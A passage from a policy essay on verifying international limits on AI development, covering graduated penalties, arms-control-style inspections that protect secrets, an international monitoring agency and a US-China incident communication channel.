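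Graduated penalties also give a violator a reason to stop early. Pauly gives the example of a law that punishes robbery with death, which might lead robbers to kill their victims because the penalty for murder would be no worse. Similarly, a government that expected a missile strike whenever a company exceeded its limit on agents' computation might decide that it would face nothing worse for starting a full recursion.

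A fast violator could accept each small penalty and finish before the large one. Sanctions that take a year to work would come too late to stop a four-week recursion. The suspension of suspicious work would therefore have to come first and take effect within hours, while economic penalties could follow more slowly.

### Separating compliance from secrets

These protections would make attacks less likely, but the host would still worry about spying. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they negotiated the 1987 treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final treaty gave inspectors less access. At one Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning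 the design of the permitted ones.

Daley wants the same property in AI monitoring and calls it filterability. The host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. Filterability would be easier to achieve for a chip count than for a ban on fully automated research, because inspectors checking whether a person had directed an experiment might have to read about the experiment itself.

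An international agency might handle the information instead of the rival's officials. Coe and Vaynman note that this would resolve the conflict in principle, but only if both sides trusted the agency to report cheating and keep out spies. The allegations about UNSCOM will make it harder for the agency to earn that trust. The agency could choose staff from countries that neither side controls, forbid them to share raw records with any government, and let the host search its equipment. It could also punish leaks by suspending the inspection rights of the country that benefited.

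### Using the incident channel

The communication channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 could help before any treaty exists. If an American training run failed and engineers suspected a cyberattack, officials could ask China about it before retaliating, and China could offer evidence that it was not responsible. This would be especially useful if Russia had carried out the attack.

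Governments could also use the channel to explain activities that a rival might misread, such as suddenly shutting down a facility or building a new underground power supply. China might not believe an American explanation, but it could check the explanation against its own intelligence. The explanation would be more convincing if it arrived before China asked for it.

Such a channel could also carry assurances. An American official who complained about a Chinese project could say exactly what China would have to stop, what evidence would settle the complaint, and which American preparations would end in return. Without those details, Chinese officials would have to guess whether stopping the project would make them safer.
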